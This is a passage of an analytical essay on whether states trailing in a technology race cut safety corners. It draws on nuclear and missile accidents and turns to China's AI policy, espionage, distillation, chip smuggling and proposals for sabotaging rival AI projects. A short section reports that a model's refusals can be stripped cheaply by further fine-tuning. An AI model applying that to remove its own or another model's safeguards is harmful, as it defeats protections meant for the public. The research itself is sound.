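Even so, Windscale's neighbors knew about the fire within days. On 29 September 1957, eleven days before the operators found the fire, a tank of waste exploded at Mayak. Soviet officials eventually moved about 10,000 people but did not publicly admit the explosion until 1989. Britain and the Soviet Union were both behind the United States, but their governments treated the people downwind very differently.

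### The R-16

By 1960, the United States had begun to deploy intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union had launched one first, the R-7, but it took many hours to prepare and had only a few launch pads. Its successor, the R-16, could stand ready for much longer because its fuel and oxidizer did not need to be kept extremely cold, but they were poisonous and ignited on contact with each other.

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted the R-16 missile quickly, and its managers hoped to fly it before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November. *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), Asif Siddiqi's history of the Soviet space program, describes what followed. On 23 October, engineers found a propellant leak and electrical faults in the first R-16, which was already fueled. Draining it would have caused a long delay. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, had them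 repair it on the pad and sat nearby to hurry them along. About half an hour before the planned launch on 24 October, the second stage fired and ignited the first stage beneath it. Nedelin died, and estimates of the total dead range from about 75 to 126.

Leonid Brezhnev, who later led the country, ran the inquiry. His commission found that far too many people had been on the pad and that the managers had been overconfident about the missile's safety, but it punished nobody. Newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and the Soviet press did not report the truth until 1989. The next R-16 flew in February 1961, so the shortcut delayed the program by more than three months.

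This case has some of the clearest evidence of hurry. It is less clear how much of the hurry came from trailing the United States, because Soviet managers also rushed to finish dams and steelworks in time for anniversaries. The case also doesn't fit the idea that officials pass the danger on to others, because Nedelin's own share of the harm was as high as it could be. He seems to have badly misjudged the chance of an explosion (δ in the inequality), and sharing the harm doesn't make decision-makers more careful if they don't believe it will happen.

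### A live warhead over China

China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 but had no proven way to deliver one. On 27 October 1966, a crew in northwest China launched a DF-2A missile with a live nuclear warhead. It flew roughly 900 kilometers over Chinese territory and exploded as planned at the Lop Nur test site in Xinjiang, with a yield of about 12 kilotons.

John Lewis and Xue Litai tell the story in *China Builds the Bomb* (1988). Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the program, wrote in his memoirs that the consequences would have been dreadful if the warhead had gone off early or the missile had strayed, but he went to the launch site anyway. Chinese accounts also mention foreign taunts that China had a bullet but no gun, which suggests that being behind was part of the motive. China had hostile relations with both superpowers and needed them to believe that its bomb would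 work.

Premier Zhou Enlai demanded extremely careful preparation. The program flew rehearsals without nuclear material, fitted the missile with a device to destroy it if it went off course, and evacuated people from under parts of the flight path. The engineers had also had four years to improve the missile, the DF-2A, since an earlier version crashed on its first flight in 1962. But rehearsals could not make it safe to fly a live warhead over towns, and the engineers could have learned most of what they needed to know about the missile by testing it with a dummy warhead.

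As far as is known, the flight harmed nobody, and Beijing announced the success the same day. If the missile had come down on a town, historians would probably treat the test as a classic example of recklessness, even though the decision would have been the same.

### How well the pattern holds

| Program | Was the design proven? | Who was harmed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb and Mayak, 1945–1956 | Yes, a copy of the American bomb | Workers and villagers | Mostly in the late 1980s |
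| Windscale, 1957 | No, air cooling was new at that scale | People downwind | Within days, but the full inquiry only in 1988 |
| R-16, 1960 | No, it was on its first flight | Engineers, soldiers and their commander | 1989 |
| Chinese missile test, 1966 | Partly, after earlier flights and rehearsals | Nobody, as far as is known | The same day |

The Soviet bomb program is the only clear case of caution about the project combined with carelessness about people. The Chinese test comes fairly close. Zhou's precautions protected both the mission and the public, but the remaining danger fell on people who had no say in it. The R-16's managers were careless about both the project and people, risking the missile, the launch pad and their own lives. Britain chose a new reactor design partly to protect the public, then ran the reactors too hard.

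The caution in this pattern may also have more to do with coming second than with being a state. A trailing actor can copy what others have already shown to work. Companies do this too, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models.

The evidence for secrecy is stronger. In all three programs that had accidents, officials hid or played down what had happened, and in the Soviet cases nobody outside could hold them accountable. This doesn't show that secrecy caused the accidents, since it may only have made their causes harder to correct.

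### Accidents in leading programs

The United States led the nuclear race throughout this period and had serious accidents of its own. On 1 March 1954, it tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Barton Hacker's history of American test safety, *Elements of Controversy* (1994), describes how the commanders went ahead even though the winds had become less favorable overnight. Fallout reached more than 200 Marshall Islanders, whom the Navy took two to three days to evacuate, and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September.

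The American authorities first issued a reassuring statement that mentioned no burns. When the fishing boat reached Japan, a newspaper there broke the story and the accident became an international scandal. The United States enlarged the danger zone for its remaining tests that spring and paid Japan $2 million in compensation. In the earlier calculation, k had jumped from nearly 0 to 1 because some of the victims had sailed home to a country with a free press. The Marshall Islanders, who had no such press at home, waited much longer for compensation.

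Nobody had tested a bomb like Bravo, so its designers had no earlier result to copy. Leaders face this danger more than laggards do.

The United States may have felt the pressure of a close race, since the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device of its own seven months earlier. But leaders have taken large risks with no rival close behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* attributes the first atomic test, which went ahead in July 1945 despite the worry about igniting the atmosphere, partly to American fear of a German bomb, but Germany had surrendered two months earlier. The paper also describes President Eisenhower secretly allowing American commanders in Europe to respond to a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons without asking him, even though he knew that someone down the chain of command might do something foolish.

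A government-funded study in the 1990s estimated that Hanford, the American equivalent of Mayak, released about 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1947. That is more than ten times what the Windscale fire released, even by high estimates. Most lists of nuclear disasters omit Hanford because the iodine was released during normal operation. The United States also kept the scale of the releases secret, and people living nearby didn't learn of it until 1986.

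The four trailing programs are therefore a biased sample. Three of them are famous because something went wrong, and a search for disasters among trailing states is bound to find some. Trailing countries also outnumbered leaders. In nuclear weapons, the United States led, while the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China trailed. If each of the five had the same 50% chance of a serious accident, we would expect two accidents among the trailing countries and 0.5 in the United States. Trailing countries would then account for 80% of expected accidents, even if they were no more reckless than the leader.

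A fairer test is to compare programs at the same stage. Mayak and Hanford both made plutonium in a hurry with a new technology. *Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers*, a study of Mayak's workers, reports that their exposure was substantial, particularly while the technology was still being developed.

The novelty cited in the Mayak study can't fully explain the doses there, because Hanford's workers received far smaller ones in the same decade. Possible reasons for the difference include trailing in the race, Stalin's dictatorship, and the poverty of a country that had just lost some 27 million people in a war. Britain was also behind, but it treated its workers and neighbors much better. There are too few cases to separate these causes properly, but the political system seems to have mattered at least as much as the position in the race.

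For the estimate about China, this evidence belongs in q, the probability based on everything except the companies. It should probably raise q a little for projects that the state runs in secret. It is much less informative about a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use.

### China's security apparatus today

On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on AI in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. His ministry runs foreign intelligence and the secret police, so it is China's closest counterpart to the bureaucracies in the historical cases.

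Chen listed six risks, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). The first was a threat to China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security" from hostile forces using AI to spread rumors cheaply. The second was hacking. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws, but he didn't claim that anyone had used them against China. The other four were espionage and leaks, foreign technology controls, disruption to the way officials govern society, and changes in warfare.

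None of the six risks is AI escaping human control. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times column from the same week, points out that the article does not mention human extinction either. Chen did worry about AI that people can't fully rely on. The Chinese text in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a report on a financial news site, warns that outsiders could take over devices through popular open-source AI agents, but in that example a person still does the harm.

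Chen wrote that whoever can use algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. He also accused unnamed countries of using their lead in computing power and models to hold others back. An official might write this way if he thought that losing the race would be very bad (a high e) and that a rival was closing off other ways to catch up (a low s). Together with a list of dangers that leaves out loss of control, these statements seem to reflect the worrying combination of beliefs, in which a government fears defeat more than it fears the technology.

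There are good reasons not to read too much into what Chen said. His job is to warn about foreign enemies, and a security minister who wants a bigger role in AI policy will naturally describe AI as a security problem. His remedies were also fairly cautious. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists a platform for monitoring AI risks, stronger security reviews, faster legislation, and more research on chips and software. Cowhig's *2026* (2026) translates a passage in which Chen called innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement, a formula that could justify almost any decision.

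Other parts of the Chinese state do talk about losing control of AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea through official guidance since 2024 and quotes a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control". Xinhua, the state news agency, published a commentary on the speech, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), that repeated Xi's comparison of AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The regulator that published Chen's article released guidance a day later naming loss of control as a core risk.

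All of this evidence comes from statements, and the evidence about what the security services do is thinner and less reassuring. Martin notes that Chen left out China's own use of AI in hacking, and that Beijing routinely denies hacking anyone. Leaked documents reported earlier in 2026 appeared to describe a state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on critical infrastructure in neighboring countries, and possibly for training AI to help with them. If the documents are genuine, someone in the Chinese state is willing to develop a dangerous use of AI when the likely victims live abroad. That is consistent with the carelessness in the historical cases. But leading states develop cyberweapons too, and criminals have stolen some from the United States and used them, so the documents are not evidence that being behind made China act this way.

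### Whether a party that wants control would fear AI

In CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), Max Tegmark argued more hopefully that the Chinese government wants to stay in charge, so it would have a reason not to build AI more capable than people even if the United States didn't exist. Thorbecke argued similarly in December 2026 that Chinese officials may dismiss talk of extinction as American fearmongering, but they gain little from uncontrolled AI if it threatens the party's hold on power.

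Tegmark's evidence was a story he had heard from Elon Musk. Musk said he had told Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would control China instead of the Communist Party. The officials reacted strongly, and China issued rules for generative AI less than a month later. The story is secondhand, and the timing doesn't show much because China had already published a draft of those rules in April 2023, before Musk's visit to Beijing at the end of May.

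The argument doesn't depend on the story. It implies that L is close to 1 for loss of control, because an AI system that nobody could stop would threaten China's leaders directly, whereas the contamination of the Techa River never threatened Stalin. This important difference from the historical cases gives the party a selfish reason to be careful.

Fear of losing power gives a ruling party reason to be careful about only some of AI's risks. The party may put most of its effort into controlling what chatbots tell people about politics, and a model that follows those rules perfectly can still help someone attack a hospital's computers. AI could also strengthen the party's hold through surveillance and propaganda, or protect it from a foreign enemy. A leader who thinks falling behind is the bigger threat to the party will conclude from the same fear that it should be less cautious.

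Wanting control also doesn't guarantee having it. Stalin's government was determined to stay in charge, but the fear that made its officials obey also gave them reasons to hide bad news. China has had the same problem. In early 2003, officials concealed the true number of SARS cases in Beijing until a retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, wrote to the media. The leadership then fired the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. The firings could have taught other officials either to control epidemics or to prevent leaks. A lab manager or colonel whose AI system behaved strangely in a test would face a similar choice about whether to report it.

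The best evidence for the party-control argument would be a case in which Chinese officials held back a working military or intelligence system because they weren't sure they could control it. Such a decision would almost certainly be secret, and so would a decision to go ahead.

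## What a state can do instead of cutting corners

The inequality (1 − s)·e·(1 − σ) > δ·L describes when a trailing actor gambles, where s is its chance of catching up without the gamble. A state can try to raise s by sending spies, ignoring smuggling, paying for a whole industry, threatening the leader or negotiating with it. But some of these options are dangerous in themselves, and a state can use them while still letting its labs rush.

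### Espionage and distillation

The clearest AI espionage case decided in court is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Starting in May 2022, Ding copied confidential files about Google's AI chips, and the software that makes thousands of them work together, to a personal account while he was setting up an AI company in China. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a government talent program in Shanghai, in which he offered to help China's computing infrastructure reach international standards, but the case does not show that the Chinese government directed the theft.

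Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to obtain jet engine technology from GE Aviation, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. China said the United States had made up the charges. Another prosecution failed in 2024, when a federal judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese chipmaker, of stealing designs from the American memory company Micron, although its Taiwanese partner had pleaded guilty to a related charge. None of these cases involved the trained parameters (weights) of an AI model.

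Labs can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the model, by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass on the reasoning ability of its R1 model to smaller ones. The exchanges attributed to MiniMax could therefore teach a model a great deal, while those attributed to DeepSeek would be more of a supplement to other training data.

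The White House made similar accusations in a memo that spring. Chinese officials call them groundless. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account records, and the company competes with the labs it accused. But Anthropic also cites Chinese sources, including an article in a state-owned outlet that described distillation as a "back door" that the country's labs depend on. That is hard to reconcile with the official denial. It is less clear that distillation is illegal, since Anthropic itself asks Congress to clarify that it is.

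American companies and researchers copy too. In 2023, researchers at Stanford built a chatbot, Alpaca, for less than $600 by training a Meta model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. In 2025, Meta, which was trailing, hired researchers away from OpenAI with pay packages, some reportedly worth $100 million or more. A state mostly adds protection, since an American lab that opened thousands of false accounts would expect a lawsuit, while a Chinese lab is largely beyond the reach of American courts.

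Copying replaces some risky development, because a lab that knows what works can skip a lot of experiments. It doesn't replace testing, and a lab can copy and cut corners at the same time. Uber was well behind Google in self-driving cars when it bought a start-up from a former Google engineer, Anthony Levandowski, in 2016. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google. Uber settled Google's lawsuit in February 2018 for shares worth about $245 million, while denying that it had used Google's secrets. A month later, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had cut the number of safety operators in each car from two to one.

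### Whether a copied model keeps its safeguards

A thief who stole a model's weights would get a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, but not the systems its developer runs to detect misuse. The thief could also remove the refusals cheaply. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Further training on ordinary, harmless examples also weakened the safeguards, though by less.

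A distilled model starts with even less, because it learns from the answers its makers chose to collect. A lab that wants a model to program well will ask about programming and see few refusals. Anthropic also said that DeepSeek had asked Claude for harmless-sounding answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own model to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was copying the restraints its government wanted and had no particular reason to copy the others.

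A model trained on another model's outputs might conceivably pick up its safeguards by accident. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers and trained a second model on those lists. The second model developed the same preference, but only when both models had started from the same base model or closely matched ones. Chinese labs mostly train their own base models, so their models probably wouldn't pick up Claude's caution this way.

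This makes distillation different from the Soviet copy of the American bomb, which was reliable because the original had already worked. A distilled model is a new system with its own faults, and its makers may not understand why the original behaves as it does. In the inequality, copying raises s but may leave δ, the risk of disaster, as high as before. Tests have found weak safeguards in Chinese models, which is consistent with this but could have other causes.

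### Smuggled and rented chips

In the largest known leak in the chip controls, TSMC made about three million dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) for a Chinese company that was secretly buying for Huawei, according to Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. Heim puts their combined computing power at about a million Nvidia H100s, more than Epoch AI expects from Huawei's whole output in 2026. Conventional smugglers, by his account, had typically moved tens of thousands of chips.

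China has also benefited from badly designed rules. The first controls on AI chips let Nvidia sell slightly modified versions, the A800 and H800, and DeepSeek trained its models on them. News of planned limits on high-bandwidth memory leaked about five months before the limits took effect, and Chinese firms used the time to stockpile enough memory for a few years.

Smuggling has grown since then. A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some of it to China. Anthropic notes that prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion in servers. No court has decided that case. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. That was legal because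 the controls covered the sale of chips, not their remote use. A bill to close the gap passed the House 369 to 22 in January 2026 but had not passed the Senate by May. The Commerce Department then moved against rented chips on its own in mid-November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Beijing usually answers that the US export controls are themselves the abuse, and that Washington stretches the idea of national security to hold back a competitor. The Chinese government has little incentive to help enforce another country's export laws, and Chinese smugglers mainly have to fear American police.

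Extra chips should make a lab somewhat safer, other things being equal, because the lab can improve its models without skipping tests and has more computing power for testing. But a supply that could stop at any moment might have the opposite effect. A lab that expects to lose its rented chips in three months has a reason to train its next model now and put off testing.

### Subsidies

The Chinese government set up its main chip investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, in 2014. Its three rounds, the last in 2024, raised nearly 690 billion yuan, or just under $100 billion. The fund buys shares in chipmakers and their suppliers. In 2025, the government also launched an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan.

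Other subsidies lower the labs' running costs. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. These chips need more power than Nvidia's to do the same work, so the discount offsets some of the extra cost. Cities also issue compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for rented computing power. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of them in 2025, which is useful to start-ups but very little compared with frontier AI spending.

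The fund's results are mixed. It backed Yangtze Memory, which makes flash memory that competes with the best foreign products, and SMIC, which has made fairly advanced processors for Huawei without the newest lithography machines. But in 2022 investigators detained several of the fund's managers for suspected corruption. Anthropic points out that Beijing began spending heavily on chips years before the export controls, and that China still can't make advanced lithography machines or enough high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's output support this.

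Chinese officials defend these programs as ordinary industrial policy, and the United States set aside about $53 billion for its own chip industry in 2022. State funding is also less of an advantage than it sounds. The Big Fund's three rounds total less than a sixth of the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. The comparison is rough because the two sums pay for different things and the fund attracts other investors. A state can wait longer for a return than most shareholders would, which probably matters more than how much it can spend.

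Some evidence suggests that China is willing to wait. The Trump administration licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. In November 2026, Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders because the country was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were many years behind, AsiaOne reported. A government that thought the race would end in 2028 would probably want every H200 it could get. But Bessent was defending his own government's policy, and companies that could rent better chips abroad had less need to buy the H200.

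Subsidizing chip production is the clearest alternative to taking risks with AI systems. If a chip factory fails, China loses money. The main danger is indirect, because a country that makes its own chips has less to lose from a confrontation once it no longer depends on foreign ones.

### Sabotage and economic pressure

A trailing state can also slow the leader down. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that any state making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals would have a reason to act whether or not the project succeeded, because the leader could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dictate to everyone else. The methods range from secretly corrupting a training run to bombing data centers. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after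 the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and says it already exists. To keep it stable, the paper suggests that states agree on what would provoke an attack, allow some inspection of data centers and build them far from cities.

The same simplified arithmetic can describe sabotage. Let m be the chance that sabotage stops the rival from winning and r the chance that it starts a war, which here counts as badly as a shared disaster. Sabotage is then better than waiting when

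m·(1 − s)·e > r

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that e = 0.3, s = 0 and L = 1, that half of gambles fail harmlessly and that a tenth end in disaster. The expected loss is 0.3 from waiting and 0.25 from cutting corners. If sabotage works half the time and starts a war 5% of the time, its expected loss is 0.2, so the state prefers it to both. Cutting corners as well would reduce the expected loss from defeat by only 0.075 while adding 0.1 from disaster, so the state would be careful in its own labs but still risk war through sabotage. If the risk of disaster were 5%, however, it would both sabotage and cut corners.

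The record of AI companies doesn't help predict whether a trailing state would attack the leader, and the two historical examples that Hendrycks and colleagues give are not very close parallels. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. In both cases the stronger side would have attacked the weaker, and neither attack happened. Japan in 1941 is a more worrying precedent, because it attacked the much stronger United States, which had cut off its oil that summer, though the United States did not yet have nuclear weapons.

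In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that rivals can see data centers from space but can't easily see a better algorithm, so they might miss a real breakthrough or attack because of an imaginary one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive attacks are, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will let one country dominate the rest, since that country would first have to make retaliation by nuclear powers bearable. But they think China might act on a fear of American dominance even if the fear were mistaken.

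Patell and Guest propose that the United States show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Such a promise is hard to make believable, because an aggressive government could promise restraint until it was dominant and then break its word, and even a sincere government could change its mind or lose an election. They think the promise has a better chance if the rival isn't sure that dominance is possible, or expects to catch up later. In other words, a high s makes both sabotage and corner-cutting less attractive. They add in a footnote that a frightened government might instead develop AI more recklessly, so sabotage and corner-cutting could easily occur together.

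There is no public evidence that China has sabotaged an American AI project. The closest thing is a hacking campaign known as Volt Typhoon. US agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had spent years inside the networks of American power, water and transport companies, apparently preparing to disrupt them in a conflict. China denies this and has blamed criminals. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the hacking at a private meeting and linked it to American support for Taiwan. If so, the hacking would be preparation for a war over Taiwan more than a response to being behind in AI.

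China has openly used economic pressure. In 2025, it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. It said the rules protected its national security. That July, Washington allowed Nvidia to resume selling China the H20, a weaker chip than the H200, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a deal on rare-earth magnets. So economic pressure has already got China some chips, without any risk from its AI systems. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the United States was still seeking normal supplies of rare earths more than a year later.

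### Bargaining

A trailing state can offer the leader something in exchange for slowing down. Companies can hardly do this, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products may break antitrust law and would not bind foreign companies.

In September 2026, the leaders of the American labs publicly called for a slowdown. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei began the appeal with an essay on 12 September, days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety. Amodei also wanted independent auditors and international rules. *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) adds that he warned in the same announcement that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness.

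*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they faced those risks too, though he accepted that they had to strike a balance. Huawei sells AI chips, so Xu has a commercial interest in faster development, but his remark also shows a problem with asking a trailing state to slow down. If both countries slow by the same amount, the trailing state stays behind. It has more reason to agree if the leader slows more than it does or offers it something else in return, and American officials have offered neither.

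Trump and Xi met in Washington two weeks after Amodei's essay. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold another round of talks by November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Before that round, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

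That round took place around a summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. China's official summary had one line on AI, about better communication, preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Thorbecke called the military pledge the lowest imaginable bar. It is broader than the two countries' 2024 agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

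An incident channel is useful only if somebody answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the Pentagon tried to reach its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line, but they declined the call. Even a working channel wouldn't help China catch up, though a warning about an escaped AI system might reduce the harm from an accident.

The talks could matter more if they included chips. In May 2026, a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that trade negotiators were now mainly in charge of the AI discussions, and predicted that progress would center on export controls and model governance. China might then offer safety commitments in exchange for better access to chips, which would both raise s and slow its labs down. So far Washington has moved the other way, tightening the chip rules three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that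 a continued American lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

### What happens when a route closes

Suppose a state has three independent ways to catch up in time. In this invented example, copying has a 20% chance of working, using foreign chips 15%, and building its own chip industry 10%. The chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.61, so s, the chance that at least one works, is 0.39. With the other values from the earlier example, a state that bears the full harm of a disaster gambles only if s is below a third, so this one waits. If the leader then cuts off foreign chips, s falls to 0.28 and the state gambles, even though its technology is no more dangerous than before.

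This is the strongest case that tighter controls could backfire, but it leaves out their effect on the gamble. With fewer chips, a hasty deployment is less likely to win the race. If the chance that a gamble fails harmlessly rises from 50% to 70% while the risk of disaster stays the same, the state goes back to waiting. The routes are also not fully independent. Anthropic notes that distillation needs a certain amount of computing power, so a country that loses chips may also lose some of its ability to copy.

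What the evidence implies about s depends on how soon China needs to catch up. DeepSeek needed only four months to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model, and Chinese companies have found a way around most of the chip rules so far. Both facts raise s for the next year or two, although copying alone tends to leave a follower some months behind the leader. The November 2026 rules lower s if Washington enforces them. For the 2030s, s depends mostly on China's chip industry, which has gained a large share of its home market but still produces very little compared with Nvidia.

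What the leaders believe about s matters more for their decisions than its true value, and people in China give different accounts of it. Asia Times found in July 2026 that Chinese commentators largely agreed that more curbs would only push the country's companies toward self-sufficiency. People who want the curbs lifted would say that whether or not they believed it. According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese labs have said they worry about falling further behind because they lack computing power, but they also have a reason to complain, since they want more chips.

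The executives may also have less time. A government can put up with second-best models until its chip industry matures in the 2030s, but a start-up with impatient shareholders can't wait that long, and the Big Fund's investments in chip factories do little for it in the meantime. So s can be fairly high for the Chinese state and low for one of its labs, which might then cut corners even if its government was content to move slowly.

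## How China has regulated its own labs when behind and when confident

Unlike a trailing company, a trailing state can make every lab on its territory slow down. China is a useful test of whether a trailing state would do so, because over the past ten years its leaders have felt behind in AI at some times and confident at others.

### Four periods

Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that China regulates AI loosely when it feels technologically weak and strictly when it feels strong. Their historical study, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, compares policy documents from 2017 to mid-2025 with economic figures and the record of Chinese AI companies, and tracks which ministries gained influence. It has no independent measure of how confident Chinese leaders felt, so Singer and Sheehan infer this from China's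 technical achievements and, to some extent, from the policies they want to explain, which makes the argument slightly circular.

In the first period, from 2017 to early 2020, the government announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, spent heavily and wrote few rules. Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017, up from 11% the year before. The science ministry ran the effort, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, played a minor part.

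By 2020, Chinese companies dominated the market for facial recognition, and many in the party believed that China had largely caught up. In the crackdown that followed, the government stopped the share listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and nearly wiped out the private tutoring industry. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and required companies to file their algorithms in a new registry.

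That confidence ended when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A month earlier, the United States had restricted chip exports, and at the time the controls looked like they might threaten the survival of Chinese AI. In April 2023, the CAC published a draft regulation that required developers to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and outputs, which nobody could do. Scholars published objections, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, published in July, was milder. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, signed it second after the CAC, a sign of its influence because the order of signatures matters. The government also postponed its plans for a general AI law. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an article on the new approach "Failing to develop is the greatest threat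 to security".

China's confidence returned in early 2025 with DeepSeek's R1 model. Officials in DeepSeek's home province reportedly began screening its investors, and some of its staff handed in their passports. In March, regulators adopted rules that require labels on AI-generated content. Singer and Sheehan saw these as early signs of another tightening of regulation, but they didn't predict one, because the economy was still weak.

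| Period | How leaders saw China's position | Economic growth | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | About 6.5% a year | Light |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Strict |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Looser |
| From early 2025 | Confident | Weak economy | Signs of tightening |

The third period is the closest the record comes to a direct test of the argument about export controls. China felt behind, partly because of the controls, and its regulators softened a draft. But the economy was also in the most trouble then.

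### Position or the economy

The rival explanation is that China loosens its rules when it needs growth. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, a month before the milder rules came out, and property investment had fallen by 10%. The government was also easing its pressure on property developers and internet platforms at the time, which a weak economy explains but a lag in AI does not.

Singer and Sheehan's figures show healthy growth in China before 2020, when the rules were light. This fits the explanation based on China's position and not the one based on its economy. Singer and Sheehan write that confidence and growth moved together until 2025, which would make the two explanations impossible to separate, but the period before 2020 seems to separate them.

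The early years are a poor test, however. Few AI products worried the party then, so the rules may have been light only because regulators hadn't yet written stricter ones. The crackdown is a poor test too, because market share in facial recognition can't explain why the government destroyed the tutoring industry. Xi Jinping's campaign against the wealth and power of large companies is a better explanation.

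The period since 2025 is the best test because China has been confident while its economy has been weak. It should have tightened its rules if confidence drives regulation, and loosened them if the economy does. It has mostly tightened them. 信報財經新聞's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reports that an NDRC official acknowledged in mid-2026 that the economy still faced difficulties. At the same press conference, a spokesman promised to speed up the AI law. On 3 November, the NDRC said that China leads the world in how fast it develops AI and how widely it uses it, according to the Japanese edition of People's Daily. It again promised that day to speed up the law.

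This supports Singer and Sheehan, although the official also said that growth had picked up over the first half of the year. AI-related industries were growing by more than 30%, so the government may have thought they could bear more rules regardless of how the rest of the economy did.

China is also confident despite the gap of about eight months that US government testers measured in 2026. On Singer and Sheehan's account, how China regulates its labs depends on whether its leaders feel behind. If they judge their position by how many factories and phones use AI, export controls could keep China behind in models without making them feel behind.

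### What a lab must do before a release

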